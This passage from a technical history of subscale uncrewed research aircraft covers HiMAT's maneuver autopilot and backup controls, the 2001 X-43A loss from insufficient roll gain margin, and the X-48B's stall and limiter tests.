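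HiMAT first flew with the control laws for reduced stability on its 13th flight, halfway through the program. Engineers had saved time on the ground but then used several flights to collect data that a wind tunnel could have supplied.

### Making the most of each flight

HiMAT's small size limited its flight time. It was 0.44 times as long as the full-size fighter, so it had only about 0.44³, or 0.085, times the volume for fuel and instruments. But it needed about 0.44², or 0.19, times the thrust, and so would have burned fuel at roughly 0.19 times the rate. If fuel filled the same share of both aircraft, HiMAT could stay up only about 0.44 times as long, and would need about 2.3 times as many flights to spend the same time in the air. This rough calculation agrees with Deets and colleagues, who estimated that HiMAT would need more than twice as many flights as the full-size fighter to collect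 the same data.

The team tried to make up for this by getting more data from each flight, but the maneuvers were hard to fly from the ground. One was the windup turn, in which the aircraft turns more and more tightly while holding its speed and altitude. The researchers wanted the load to increase by 0.2g per second, with the Mach number within 0.01 of its target and the altitude within 150 meters.

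This gets harder as the load increases. To stay level, an aircraft must bank until the vertical part of its lift equals its weight, so the cosine of the bank angle is 1 divided by the load in g. At 2g the correct angle is 60°, and an allowance of half a g either way covers angles from about 48° to 66°. At 8g the angle is about 83°, and the same allowance covers a range of less than one degree. The pilot also had to do this without feeling the aircraft rock and shake.

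NASA's solution was a flight test maneuver autopilot, a program in a second ground computer that took over the stick and throttle during a maneuver. The pilot flew to the right altitude, chose the maneuver with a set of switches, and could take back control by squeezing a trigger. *Development and Flight Test of an Experimental Maneuver Autopilot* (Duke, Jones and Roncoli, 1986) compared the autopilot's windup turns with the pilots'. The pilots took about 80 seconds, let the load rise unevenly and exceeded the limits on both speed and altitude. The autopilot took about 50 seconds and flew three almost identical turns. It stayed within the altitude limit but exceeded the speed limit when the afterburner came on. On one 25.5-minute flight, the autopilot was in control 53 percent of the time.

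On HiMAT, a pilot on the ground dealt with the unexpected, and an autopilot flew short programmed maneuvers that needed precision. But the autopilot depended on accurate knowledge of how the aircraft would respond. When the autopilot first attempted the 8g turn, the aircraft became unstable in roll, and engineers needed a week to correct the problem. Duke and colleagues considered this dependence the most significant problem they met. An autopilot that worked only on aircraft engineers already understood well would have little value for testing new ones.

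### Preparing for a single failure

HiMAT's designers accepted more structural risk than they would have with a pilot aboard, but the program required that no single failure should destroy a vehicle. HiMAT had to reach the lakebed and land even after a failure, whereas earlier remotely piloted research vehicles could rely on a parachute or on a helicopter to catch them.

Rezek writes that HiMAT landed on skids because the midair recovery system had sometimes failed and leaving out the parachutes freed weight for experiments. But landing was hard work for the pilot, who could not judge height well from the television picture over the last hundred meters, so a flight engineer had to read out the altitude.

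To satisfy the rule, Rockwell and NASA duplicated the onboard computers, hydraulics, electrical supply and radio receivers, and fitted three of each critical motion sensor. One onboard computer held a backup control system that could recover the aircraft from extreme positions, fly it in a circle and land it with little help. This system took over automatically after certain failures or a loss of signal. An engineer in the back seat of a TF-104G chase aircraft could also direct the backup system.

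The team spent about 2,200 hours running simulations to test all this equipment before the first flight. Evans and Schilling describe four kinds, from one that ran entirely in software to one that included the aircraft itself. Another of the four linked ten computers, and the team used it to check the backup system and to train pilots for failures.

Connecting the real aircraft to the simulation created a timing problem. The aircraft's onboard computer needed a new pitch reading every 4.5 milliseconds, but the main simulation computer took 18.75 milliseconds to produce one. The delay made the controls oscillate in a way they would not have in flight. The team had to add five analog computers to speed up the simulation, and later replaced them with a faster digital processor.

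The backup system was soon needed, partly because of faults in the new equipment. The two aircraft switched to backup control 24 times during the program, including 12 times in the first three flights. In some positions, the aircraft's receivers picked up too weak a signal. Engineers solved this by combining the signals from two antennas.

The most serious failure happened on the fifth flight, on July 8, 1980. NASA traced it to metal slivers from a gasket, which disabled one of the units that received commands from the ground. HiMAT was about 90 kilometers from base when it switched to backup control. Dana turned it around and flew it back, but the landing gear did not come down. He climbed away and tried again to lower it, as did the engineer in the chase aircraft. With fuel running low, Dana let the backup system land the aircraft on its belly at 185 knots, and it slid for about a kilometer.

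Investigators blamed the landing-gear failure on new software that nobody had tested adequately. They recommended testing all the on-off commands sent by radio, including with one or both receiving units not working. This suggests the team had not fully checked how the gear command would work after a receiving unit failed. Later fixes included an emergency switch on the ground that bypassed part of the normal system.

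Two separate faults had therefore occurred on one flight, and the single-failure rule covered only one. The backup system still saved the aircraft. Descriptions of the damage range from almost none to "substantial but repairable", and HiMAT made its next free flight on October 28. Neither of the two HiMAT vehicles was ever lost.

Some later teams accepted more risk in return for a simpler aircraft. Deets and Purifoy's *Operational Concepts for Uninhabited Tactical Aircraft* describes the X-36, a small remotely piloted jet that flew in 1997. It had an emergency parachute but no backup control system, and it made 31 flights in less than a year without significant problems. Its success shows that a team could fly a sophisticated subscale aircraft without backups like HiMAT's. It does not prove that HiMAT's backups were unnecessary, because the X-36 flew at half HiMAT's maximum airspeed and used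 much newer technology.

### What HiMAT cost

Rockwell's contract for the two aircraft was $17.3 million, or about $8.7 million each, when an F-16 cost roughly $10.2 million. Preparing the HiMATs for flight raised the total to about $23 million.

Deets and colleagues convert this to $40 million in 1984 dollars. They put the cost of a full-size research aircraft such as the X-29A, a piloted jet with forward-swept wings, at roughly more than $100 million. HiMAT therefore cost less than half as much, but this was a far smaller proportional saving than the F-15 model's.

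Much of HiMAT's cost was in the software for its control system, and a smaller aircraft does not need less software. Early estimates did not account for this, because they were based on the assumption that cost would fall with weight. The program also took about ten years, including three of flying. That total was typical for a crewed research aircraft, while the F-15 model and other simple remotely piloted vehicles had taken two or three years.

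Flying HiMAT also took many people. Landis counts two pilots in the B-52, one on the ground, two people in the TF-104G and sometimes another in a second chase aircraft. A mission could occupy almost the whole pilots' office, which led to a joke about how many pilots it takes to fly an unmanned aircraft. NASA had removed the pilot from the most dangerous aircraft, but it still needed up to five people in the air to support each flight.

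### What the data were worth

Researchers from each technical area rated HiMAT's data against their experience with full-size crewed aircraft. The ratings are subjective, and the researchers judged the quantity of data against goals that were often narrower than usual.

| Research area | Quantity | Quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads on the composite structure | Marginal | Excellent | Very good |
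| Wing and canard twist | Marginal | Excellent | Very good |
| Air pressure on the wing and canard | Adequate | Excellent | Excellent |
| Spare power in turns | Marginal | Good | Fair |
| Buffet (shaking near the stall) | Adequate | Fair | Fair |
| Stability and control | Adequate | Good | Good |
| Reduced static stability | Marginal | Good | Fair |
| Digital flight controls | Adequate | Excellent | Excellent |
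| Engine controls | Marginal | Good | Good |

The data was often excellent in quality, but no area got more than an adequate quantity, as expected from an aircraft with so little room for fuel and instruments. The measurements of spare power in turns, which show whether an aircraft can sustain a given turn, were rated only fair overall. HiMAT's main performance goal therefore depended on some of its weaker data.

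The data were also better for checking design methods than for predicting how a particular fighter would perform. Nobody built the full-size version, so unlike with the F-15, there was no full-size aircraft to compare with the small one. The full-size wing would probably also have had a different internal structure. The small aircraft's success did not confirm every method behind it, because some technologies had performed worse than predicted and others better, and the errors had partly cancelled out.

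HiMAT was least useful for judging how the full-size fighter would feel to fly, because its pilot sat on the ground and its motions did not scale properly to those of the larger aircraft. Deets and colleagues found its handling data useful mainly for learning how to land other remotely piloted vehicles.

They also reported that pilots supported follow-on programs less for uncrewed aircraft than for crewed ones. They could not measure the effect of this attitude, but had no doubt that it contributed to HiMAT's relatively early end. Rockwell had built the aircraft in sections so that NASA could later try other wings and engine nozzles, but NASA never flew any of them, which Putnam and Robinson blame on a lack of money. Making the outer wing panels removable still affected the design, because those panels had to provide nearly all of the wing's twist.

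## The X-43A scramjet aircraft and the loss of its first flight

NASA built three X-43As, small uncrewed aircraft meant to test a scramjet, an engine for hypersonic flight. Each was to fly once on a programmed path and then sink in the Pacific, so engineers could not adjust its hardware or control laws between flights, as they could with HiMAT, which landed after every flight. On June 2, 2001, the rocket carrying the first X-43A began to break up 13.5 seconds after release, long before the scramjet could start. The other two flew successfully in 2004.

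The X-43A was part of Hyper-X, a program that NASA began in 1996 and says cost about $230 million over eight years. The two successful flights produced about 21 seconds of scramjet power in total, at a program cost of roughly $11 million per second.

### Why the engine had to fly

An ordinary jet engine compresses air with spinning blades. A ramjet does not need them, because from about Mach 3 the aircraft's own speed compresses the air enough. A ramjet slows the air to below the speed of sound before burning fuel in it, and above about Mach 6 this slowing heats the air too much for the engine to work well. In a scramjet, short for supersonic-combustion ramjet, the air stays supersonic throughout the engine. A scramjet takes its oxygen from the atmosphere, so the vehicle can be smaller and lighter than a rocket, which carries its own.

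At Mach 7, air passed the 12-foot (3.7-meter) length of the X-43A in about two thousandths of a second, so the hydrogen fuel had even less time to mix with the air and burn.

The aircraft's body was also part of the engine. The underside of the nose compressed the incoming air, and the exhaust expanded against the underside of the tail. Changing the angle of attack changed the air reaching the engine, and turning the fuel on or off pushed the nose up or down, so engineers couldn't measure the engine and the airframe separately and add the results.

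At Mach 7, the team could answer many of these questions in a wind tunnel. They mounted a full-scale engine and the aircraft's lower surface in a large tunnel at NASA Langley and ran the whole 20-second engine test. At Mach 10, that test would have taken more energy than the tunnel could supply, so they used two shock tunnels, which produce very short bursts of fast, hot gas. One gave 2 to 3 milliseconds of test time and the other 12, according to Marshall, Bahm and colleagues in *Overview With Results and Lessons Learned of the X-43A Mach 10 Flight*. Each run measured the engine at a single setting, so the team could not watch it start, change its fuel flow or respond as the door over its inlet opened.

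### A small aircraft on a borrowed rocket

The X-43A was a scaled-down version of a concept for a 200-foot aircraft that would cruise at Mach 10. Studies indicated that a vehicle 10 to 12 feet long could still accelerate under scramjet power. *Learning from Experience*, a set of case studies by the project's historian, Peebles, explains that managers chose 12 feet because it gave slightly better performance and more room for equipment without costing much more. They then refused to change the size, even when the equipment was hard to fit in, because each change would have meant another round of design.

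They also decided not to recover the aircraft. One proposal was to put retractable skids on its back, so that it could roll upside down and land on a runway. But the X-43A had no room to spare, and the changes would have endangered the engine test. Instead, the aircraft would send all its sensor data by radio before it hit the water.

No ground-launched rocket could bring the X-43A up to speed without major changes, so NASA mounted the X-43A on the nose of a Pegasus first stage. Pegasus is a rocket that normally launches satellites after an aircraft drops it.

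The Pegasus rocket was too powerful for a Mach 7 test. After a normal launch from 40,000 feet at Mach 0.8, the modified rocket would have reached about Mach 10. Engineers considered removing some of its solid propellant, but rejected the idea because it would have been a research project in itself. They decided instead to launch from about 24,000 feet at Mach 0.5, so that the rocket would use up its extra energy pushing through thicker air.

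Marshall, Corpening and Sherrill, in *A Chief Engineer's View of the NASA X-43A Scramjet Flight Test*, give the same reason for the low launch. The accident investigators instead attributed it to limits on the weight the B-52 launch aircraft could carry. Both explanations may be right, since removing propellant would have made the rocket lighter as well as slower.

### June 2, 2001

The B-52 carried the rocket and the X-43A, together called the stack, to a Navy test range off the California coast. The times below come from the X-43A Mishap Investigation Board's *Report of Findings X-43A Mishap* (2003).

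| Seconds after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | The stack separates from the B-52 |
| 0.38 | The rocket's autopilot switches on |
| 5.19 | The rocket motor ignites |
| 8 | The stack starts to pitch up into its climb |
| 11.5 | It begins rolling from side to side 2.5 times a second, and the swings grow |
| 13.02 | The rudder's motor reaches its current limit and the rudder stops responding |
| 13.5 | The right tail fin fails under the load |
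| 13.7 to 15 | The left fin, the rudder and the rocket's wing fail |
| 18.84 | The linkage of the X-43A's left wing fails |
| 20.87 | The rocket's data signal ends |
| 48.57 | Range control sets off the destruct charges |
| 77.57 | The X-43A's data signal ends, at about the time it hits the water |

The rolling grew out of control in about two seconds. The stack made fewer than four full swings before the rudder stalled, and the stack then turned more than 8 degrees away from the airflow. A pilot on the ground would have had almost no time to understand the problem, let alone correct it.

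The flight-termination charges blew a hole in the motor case, which cut the thrust to zero, and the shock knocked the X-43A loose. The wreckage fell in a part of the range the Navy had cleared. SpaceWar reported no injuries and no damage to other aircraft or property.

The test therefore stayed isolated and contained, but it produced no scramjet data. The team did learn that the X-43A was sturdy. Air & Space's *Debrief* recounts that it held together while the rocket threw it about.

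### Too little margin

The board could not examine the wreckage, which NASA left under about 1,200 feet of water. The board worked from the radio data and a fault tree, a branching list of everything that might have caused the loss. Of 613 possible faults, it found that 11 had contributed and 3 more might have. It ruled out an obvious possible cause, a faulty regulator that had begun venting nitrogen from the side of the stack about four seconds before the rolling started.

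The problem was in the adapted rocket. Near Mach 1, the dynamic pressure on the stack was 650 pounds per square foot, compared with about 300 on a usual Pegasus flight, because the stack was launched at a lower altitude. At a given Mach number, dynamic pressure is proportional to the pressure of the surrounding air, which is a little over twice as high at 22,000 feet as at 40,000.

At higher dynamic pressure, the motors have to push harder to turn the fins, and each degree of fin movement has a stronger effect on the vehicle. An autopilot can compensate for the stronger effect by moving the fins less, but its designers need to know accurately how the vehicle will respond.

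When the stack rolled, sensors measured the motion, the autopilot commanded a correction, and the fins moved slightly late. If a late correction is also too strong, it can roll the vehicle further in the opposite direction than it had first rolled. The next correction is then larger, and the swings grow. The board blamed the growing roll mainly on excessive gain, which is the strength of the autopilot's response.

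*Gain margin* is the factor by which the gain could rise before the swings stopped dying away. Engineers express it in decibels, where the factor equals 10^(dB/20). Before the flight, they calculated a margin of 8 decibels in roll, which meant the gain could be about 2.5 times as high before control was lost. The project required 6 decibels, a factor of about 2.0, so the design appeared to exceed the requirement. When investigators corrected the models used in the calculation, the margin fell to less than 2 decibels, so a gain increase of about 26 percent would have been enough to cause a loss of control.

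Several errors had made the margin look larger than it was. The models overstated the stiffness of the fin mechanism and misrepresented some of its electronics. Someone had made a mistake entering wind-tunnel data, and engineers had misread other results because they had too few measurements. The models also left out how heat protection changed the vehicle's outer shape. Smaller errors concerned the vehicle's mass and balance. Some of the faulty models came from Pegasus, where years of successful launches had not exposed the errors.

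The effects of errors like these multiply. For example, six hypothetical errors that each raise the gain by 12 percent would together nearly double it (1.12⁶ ≈ 1.97). That would use up almost all of a 6-decibel margin, although none of the six would look alarming by itself.

Even with all the known errors corrected, the simulated stack barely stayed under control. The corrected figures were still best estimates, and the true values could be somewhat higher or lower. The board reproduced the loss only after it combined every correction with these remaining uncertainties. Before the flight, the engineers had not varied their figures enough to see how easily the stack could lose control.

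The evidence that the margin was too small is strong, because investigators tested the fin mechanism and put a 6-percent-scale model in a wind tunnel. The last step is less certain, because anyone who can adjust many uncertain values after an accident has a good chance of finding a combination that matches it. NASA also withheld the two chapters with the detailed findings, partly because of export controls (NASA, 2003), so readers outside the investigation can't check how much each error contributed.

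### Worrying about the wrong part

Before the flight, engineers had worried most about the X-43A's separation from its rocket. The two would separate at a dynamic pressure of about 1,000 pounds per square foot, and the rocket might pitch up and hit the aircraft. Nobody had separated two vehicles of such awkward shapes under those conditions.

The team studied the problem in several wind tunnels and with different computer programs. It also used heavy blocks to test the pistons that would push the vehicles apart, and then tried the separation on the ground with a real X-43A airframe. The team found that part of the adapter joining the vehicles, which was designed to swing down out of the way, would have created shock waves that pushed the X-43A's nose down and made it lose control. Engineers fixed the part in place.

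The rocket received much less attention. The team adapted an existing wind-tunnel model of Pegasus, took a limited set of measurements, drew straight lines between them to fill the gaps, and saw no sign of a problem. Peebles argues that the project should have reviewed the rocket's whole design, but admits that the need for this was obvious only afterward.

The mistake was harder to catch because the X-43A was expendable and flew a programmed path. The HiMAT team had found the loose canard through measurements from the second and third flights, before flying any faster. The X-43A's rocket had to pass through the speed of sound on its first flight, under conditions no Pegasus had met, and nobody could turn it back once the motor was burning.

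### Getting ready to fly again

For the second flight, the team removed about 3,400 pounds of the rocket's propellant, an option it had earlier rejected. The rocket could then launch from 40,000 feet at Mach 0.8 and still release the X-43A near Mach 7. This lowered the dynamic pressure near the speed of sound, which reduced the load on the fins.

Engineers ran 11 more sets of wind-tunnel tests during the investigation and the preparations that followed, and rebuilt the models of the rocket's aerodynamics and fins. Separate groups wrote their own simulations of the boost and separation to check the main ones. Although the X-43A had not caused the loss, the team also strengthened its wing linkages and improved the software that kept the scramjet from *unstarting*, a sudden breakdown of the airflow into the engine.

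The most troublesome change was adding a second motor to each fin. According to Peebles, this raised the available torque from 1,800 foot-pounds to more than 3,000. But the second motor needed new electronics, and a fin mechanism locked up in a cold test. Engineers traced the fault to electrical noise and reduced the noise, but the problem caused a six-month delay. Before the third flight, more parts failed and one control board burned up. The team then realized that the second flight had carried the same flaw. It had no money or time for a new design, so it made what repairs it could and went ahead with the third flight.

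Peebles concludes that the original motors would have been strong enough for both flights, because launching at a higher altitude had already reduced the loads. But that judgment relies on measurements from the later flights. After the first loss, simulations still showed that the original motors might be too weak, and the staff expected NASA to cancel the project if a second flight failed.

### The flights of 2004

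Both flights went well from launch to splashdown.

| | March 27, 2004 | November 16, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned speed at separation | Mach 7.08 | Mach 9.6 |
| Actual speed at separation | Mach 6.95 | Mach 9.74 |
| Top speed under scramjet power | Mach 6.83 | Mach 9.68 |
| Approximate altitude of engine test | 95,000 feet | 110,000 feet |
| Time with fuel on | about 11 seconds | 10 to 11 seconds |
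| Effect of the engine | Accelerated the aircraft | Held its speed |

On each flight, the door over the engine's inlet opened 2.5 seconds after separation. The X-43A coasted for a few seconds with the engine open but unfueled, which gave engineers a baseline. The engine then started on a mixture of hydrogen and silane, a gas that ignites on contact with air, and switched to pure hydrogen.

Engineers calculated the thrust from the change in acceleration when the fuel came on. Voland, Huebner and McClinton (2005) report in *X-43A Hypersonic Vehicle Technology Development* that it was within 2 percent of the prediction. Pressures along the inside of the engine also agreed well with predictions and ground tests. The scramjet, the least familiar part of the project, had behaved much as expected, whereas the first vehicle had been lost because of its booster, which was of a type with a long flight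 record.

The predictions were less accurate for the aircraft as a whole. With its engine off, the X-43A slowed more than predicted. Voland and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the difference to flight conditions that differed slightly from the plan, and the rest to higher drag. The extra drag was within the uncertainty that engineers had allowed for, but it matters for a future aircraft, which can cruise only if thrust at least equals drag.

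The Mach 10 flight added the most to what engineers could learn from ground tests. Its engine ran for 10.5 seconds, as long as about 875 of the shock tunnel's 12-millisecond runs, and the flight also recorded the changes between engine settings. But the two flights tested one small engine design at only two speeds. Researchers have used the results to estimate how a 200-foot aircraft would perform, but nobody has built one to test those estimates.

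After each engine test, the X-43A glided hundreds of miles over the ocean, making small maneuvers to measure its stability. During the descent on the Mach 10 flight, the aircraft began rocking from side to side, and pressure inside the engine rose as if air were flowing through it, although sensors showed that the inlet door was closed. Marshall, Bahm and colleagues suspected that leftover silane had ignited in the engine, but couldn't explain how the air had got in. Examining the aircraft might have settled the question, but it had sunk in the Pacific.

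### Hypersonic test aircraft that come back

Stratolaunch, a company in Mojave, California, now flies an uncrewed, rocket-powered aircraft called the Talon-A. It drops from a larger aircraft, exceeds Mach 5 and returns to land on a runway without a remote pilot. Overt Defense's *Stratolaunch Completes First Flight of a Reusable Hypersonic Aircraft Since 1968* (2025) called the Talon-A2 the first reusable hypersonic aircraft since the X-15.

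Stratolaunch's reusable hypersonic testbed met all the US Defense Department's performance targets to within 1 percent on its first two flights, the company's chief executive told Albon (2025) in *Stratolaunch hits milestone with fully reusable hypersonic testbed*. By July 2026, the company had completed more than 10 hypersonic flights, several with the same vehicle (Stratolaunch, 2026). It flew most of them in the 14 months after Albon's article, whereas NASA needed almost three and a half years to launch three X-43As.

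Reuse spreads the cost of a vehicle over many tests. Engineers can also inspect it for heat damage, look for the cause of a strange reading, and correct their models before flying it again. This lets a team test gradually, as in ordinary flight testing, which wasn't possible with the X-43A. But Talon-A mostly carries other people's experiments at speeds well below the X-43A's top speed, and flying with its rocket engine doesn't show how a scramjet behaves.

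Some scramjet tests still use up the vehicle. On February 27, 2026, a rocket from Wallops Island, Virginia, launched DART AE, a hydrogen-fueled aircraft built by the Australian company Hypersonix. At 3.5 meters, it was almost the same length as the X-43A. According to ASME's *Hypersonix Fires Up Reusable, Hydrogen Fueled Flight*, the aircraft's 140 sensors radioed their readings to the ground because nobody would recover it.

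DART AE exceeded Mach 5, but according to Aviation Week's *Australian Scramjet-Powered Vehicle Makes First Hypersonic Test Flight*, the company gave no details of the scramjet's performance just after the flight. In June, the company's chief technology officer told Kadidal (2026), in *Hypersonix steps up development after DART AE validates core technologies*, that the engine was more efficient than a ground prototype about half its size. Hydrogen needs time to burn, and a larger engine gives it more room to finish. If this holds for other designs, tests of a small scramjet such as the X-43A's may underestimate the efficiency of a full-size one.

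Hypersonix plans to make its next, larger vehicle reusable, with a runway landing. That vehicle will have to survive the heat of the whole flight and stay under control until it stops on the runway, whereas the main job of NASA's X-43A was over when the inlet door closed.

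## The X-48, a small blended-wing aircraft flown to the edge of control

The X-48B was a small, slow jet that Boeing and NASA began flying in July 2007. Unlike NASA's X-43As, which each flew once and then sank, it took off and landed on wheels and made 92 flights. It was a scale model of a proposed 450-passenger *blended wing body*, an aircraft whose wings and fuselage merge into one shape that produces lift across its whole width. *Flight Testing the X-48B at the NASA Dryden Flight Research Center* (Cosentino, 2010) reports that such an aircraft could burn at least 30 percent less fuel for the space it carries. Mounting the engines on top would also make it quieter for people on the ground. Part of the fuel saving comes from leaving off the tail, and the X-48 program mainly tested whether software could keep a tailless aircraft under control.

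### Why a missing tail is a problem

An ordinary airliner's tail is far behind its center of gravity, so a small force there has a lot of leverage. The tail steadies the aircraft, and the pilot uses its hinged surfaces to point the nose. A blended wing relies instead on surfaces along the back edge of the wing, which are much closer to the center of gravity and so have less leverage. The air also does less to damp its pitching and yawing. After a stall, it might spin or tumble end over end. Larrimer (2020), in *Beyond Tube-and-Wing*, a history of the X-48, writes that a combination of such motions destroyed a Northrop YB-49A, an early flying-wing bomber.

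Wind-tunnel tests partly supported these fears. Vicroy's *Blended-Wing-Body Low-Speed Flight Dynamics* describes a 1.1-percent-scale model that could spin and tumble, but only with certain weight distributions and with its controls set to encourage the motion. Recovery controls stopped the tumbles but could not stop the spins satisfactorily.

At the start of a stall, a larger model's outer wings lost lift first. Because they were behind the center of gravity, this let the nose rise, which deepened the stall. Extending the slats, panels along the front edge of the wing, prevented this.

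The obvious precaution is to keep the angle of attack well below the stall, and Cosentino's slides show the B-2 flying-wing bomber limited in that way. Boeing wanted a blended-wing aircraft to be able to fly safely at angles slightly beyond the stall, because it could then have a smaller and lighter wing. Its safety would depend on limiters, parts of the flight-control software that stop the aircraft from exceeding a set angle or load. If a limiter failed, the aircraft might enter a spin that the crew could not stop.

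### A 500-pound airliner

Cranfield Aerospace, a British company, built two X-48Bs for Boeing at 8.5 percent of full size. The first went into a wind tunnel and the second flew. The flying aircraft had a wingspan of 20.4 feet (6.2 meters), weighed up to 525 pounds (238 kilograms) and had three small jet engines of a type sold to model-aircraft hobbyists. Its landing gear used mountain-bike shock absorbers and brakes. It steered entirely with 20 movable surfaces on its wings and winglets (upturned wingtips). Technicians bolted the slats in the extended or retracted position before each flight.

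These aircraft were expensive, though much cheaper than a full-size one. In *Subscale Flight Research Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Cosentino (2022) estimates that building a research aircraft of about this size typically costs $20 million, with design and engineering adding perhaps half as much again. His hypothetical full-size prototype costs $200 million. Like HiMAT, the X-48B could not stay up for long. Its two intended engines were late, so the team fitted three weaker ones. These burned more fuel, which shortened each flight to about 35 minutes, so the team had to fly more often.

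The pilot sat in a trailer with a stick, rudder pedals and a throttle, watching video from the aircraft's nose overlaid with flight data. A range safety officer, a test conductor and a flight-test engineer worked alongside. The trailer could also run as a simulator, and pilots rehearsed every flight in it. The X-48B carried its flight computer on board, unlike the F-15 model, whose control laws ran on the ground.

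It also carried parachutes and three airbags. A command from the range safety officer would cut fuel to the engines and open a small parachute behind the aircraft, followed by a larger one to lower it to the ground. In the spin-tunnel tests, parachutes on the wingtips had worked well against spins but tended to snag on the wings and winglets during a tumble, so engineers put a single one on a boom behind the aircraft.

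### How fast things happened

By the scaling rules, the X-48's motions ran about 3.4 times as fast as those of the full-size aircraft (1/√0.085), compared with 1.6 times for the F-15 model. The pilot's reactions were no faster, so a half-second delay in responding would be equivalent to a 1.7-second delay in the full-size aircraft. The pilot also could not feel the aircraft move or see to the side.

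One pilot could fly the X-48B, even though it was smaller in scale than the 1/9-scale models that had often needed two or more. The main reason was probably that its onboard computer adjusted the controls 200 times a second.

Wind was another difficulty. The team wanted the aircraft to handle the equivalent of a full-size landing in a 35-knot crosswind, which at this scale is only about 10 knots. They usually flew between dawn and 9 a.m., before the desert heated up and the air became rough.

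### Ordinary flight, and one dive

The first 20 flights, up to July 2008, covered takeoffs, landings, turns and sideslips, in which the aircraft moves slightly sideways through the air. Risch, Cosentino and colleagues report in *X-48B Flight-Test Progress Overview* that engineers expected good roll control that would weaken near the stall, poor yaw control throughout, and instability in pitch under some conditions.

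In flight the aircraft rolled very readily and behaved much as it had in the simulator. After the first six flights, engineers updated the control software, and the pilot found the aircraft much steadier at higher speeds. But the pilots always flew the aircraft with its control software, so their impressions could not show how stable the shape was by itself. They also graded each maneuver only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, based on what the simulator had led them to expect. As Risch and colleagues point out, no systematic standard existed for rating the handling of remotely piloted aircraft.

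The X-48B team could measure the control system's gain margin in flight, a better check than the calculations that had wrongly shown a comfortable margin for the X-43A's rocket. The X-48B's computer fed small test signals into the controls, and engineers on the ground worked out the margin from the aircraft's response within moments. Regan's *In-Flight Stability Analysis of the X-48B Aircraft* (2008) describes how they compared the results with the simulator before clearing the aircraft for harder maneuvers.

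This method could not guard against a computer that stopped working. On the sixth flight, on August 28, 2007, the flight computer reset itself, and the X-48B went into a dive and fell too low for its parachutes to save it. The computer restarted in time for Boeing's pilot, Norman Howell, to pull out of the dive and land.

Risch told Larrimer about this dive in a 2015 interview. The earlier paper by Risch and colleagues covers the flight but does not mention the dive. The X-48B had a single flight-control system with no backup, whereas HiMAT's backup had taken over 24 times. It was therefore partly luck that the X-48B program made 92 flights without losing the aircraft.

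### Into the stall

From August 2008, the pilots approached the stall in one-degree steps, gliding down with the engines idling. At each step they checked that they could still control the aircraft and push the nose back down.

Just below the predicted stall angle, the nose began to bob up and down, as it had in the simulator. At a slightly higher angle, the bobbing stopped and one wing dropped without a command from the pilot. Pilots who tried to hold the wing up with the stick delayed the drop a little but made it more abrupt. Releasing the back pressure on the stick brought the nose down and ended the stall every time. One pilot compared approaching the stall with the slats retracted to balancing the aircraft on the head of a pin.

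Wind tunnel tests had predicted the stalling angle to within 1 degree, according to Cosentino. But near the stall, the aircraft oscillated and slipped sideways more than anyone had expected. Norman Princen, Boeing's chief engineer on the project, explained that the control system had masked the problem until the software could no longer compensate for it.

Boeing changed how the software shared its commands among the 20 control surfaces. In 2009 the team repeated some of the earlier tests, and this time the stalls went well. Vicroy (2011) reports in *X-48B Blended Wing Body Ground to Flight Correlation Update* that pilots could control the aircraft up to 3 degrees beyond the angle of maximum lift. That margin is useful but small, and good software can make it look larger by keeping the aircraft steady until the controls have almost reached their limits.

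Vicroy found the largest disagreement in the pitching moment, the tendency of the air to raise or lower the nose. The cause was the post that held the model in the wind tunnel. It hardly disturbed the air around ordinary airliner models but had a large effect on a blended wing, whose whole center section produces lift. The flight measurements avoided this effect because the aircraft flew without a post.

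However, as with the F-15, researchers had already got some of the answers from a smaller, simpler model. In 2005, they flew a 5-percent-scale version inside a large wind tunnel at NASA Langley, attached only to a slack cable, and those tests predicted the limits of steady flight well.

### Losing an engine

If an engine on one side fails, the remaining thrust swings the nose toward the dead engine. An ordinary aircraft uses its rudder to stay straight, but a blended wing has so little yaw control that engine failure worried the designers. As the 5-percent model slowed down in the Langley wind tunnel, it ran short of yaw control first. Its software compensated with roll and pitch, and the model reached its minimum speed when either roll or pitch control ran out too.

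The X-48B's pilots first reduced each engine to idle in turn, then two engines together, and had no difficulty. In September and October 2009, they looked for the lowest speed at which they could keep control with uneven thrust. The early flights had shown that the simulator represented the engines poorly, and engineers corrected this before the final limiter tests.

An outer engine also failed for real on two flights. Cosentino reports that the software corrected the yaw so well that the pilot did not notice, which is good evidence that the system worked. But a pilot who feels no change needs a warning display to know that the aircraft is already using some of its limited yaw control.

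### Attacking the limiters

On five flights in February and March 2010, pilots tried to force the X-48B past its limiters for angle of attack, sideslip and load. The team called these flights "departure limiter assaults."

To test the limits on load and angle of attack together, the pilot tightened a turn at constant speed until the aircraft reached its maximum load, then let it slow down while holding the same bank. As the speed fell, the wing needed a higher angle of attack to produce the same lift, until the aircraft was at both limits at once. To test the sideslip limiter, the pilot abruptly pushed a rudder pedal all the way down.

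Boeing's engineers found that the aircraft usually exceeded its sideslip limit by less than half a degree. The angle-of-attack limiter also worked satisfactorily. They had reduced the overshoot of both limiters by making the software resist more strongly when the aircraft approached a limit quickly. Two more flights tested stalls in a turn.

This is stronger evidence than the two tests of the F-15's stall inhibiter, because the team tried different slat settings and centers of gravity and measured the overshoot. But the evidence comes from only five flights, and the usual calm morning air would not have tested the limiters much against gusts. A limiter can block a pilot's command, but it can react to a gust only after the aircraft has started to move.

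The team never deliberately flew the aircraft past its limits into a spin or tumble, and Vicroy lists these motions among the areas with no flight data to compare with the wind-tunnel results. Like the F-15 model, the X-48B had no crew to protect, and it carried a parachute designed to stop a spin, but its managers used the aircraft to show that the software could prevent one. They left the question of whether a pilot could recover if the software failed to spin-tunnel tests, which had produced discouraging results.

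The safety claim in the announcement that followed was limited to low-speed flight. Fay Collier, who managed NASA's Environmentally Responsible Aviation project, which included the X-48B, said the team had shown it could fly tailless aircraft "to the edge of the low-speed envelope, safely," according to AVweb's *NASA’s Blended Wing Body Passes Controllability Test*.

### A quieter version

The X-48B made its last flight on November 24, 2010. Cranfield then turned it into the X-48C, a model of a quieter airliner. Cranfield removed the winglets, put two slanted fins beside the engines and extended the rear deck to block more engine noise. The two versions made 122 flights in total, according to both Larrimer's log of every flight and AIN's *Boeing, NASA Complete X-48C Blended Wing Body Flights* (2013).

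| | X-48B | X-48C |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 92 | 30 |
| Dates | July 2007 to November 2010 | August 2012 to April 2013 |
| Engines | Three, 54 pounds of thrust each | Two, 88 pounds each |
| Steepest stall test, slats extended | 24° | 24° |
| Steepest stall test, slats retracted | 15° | 16° |
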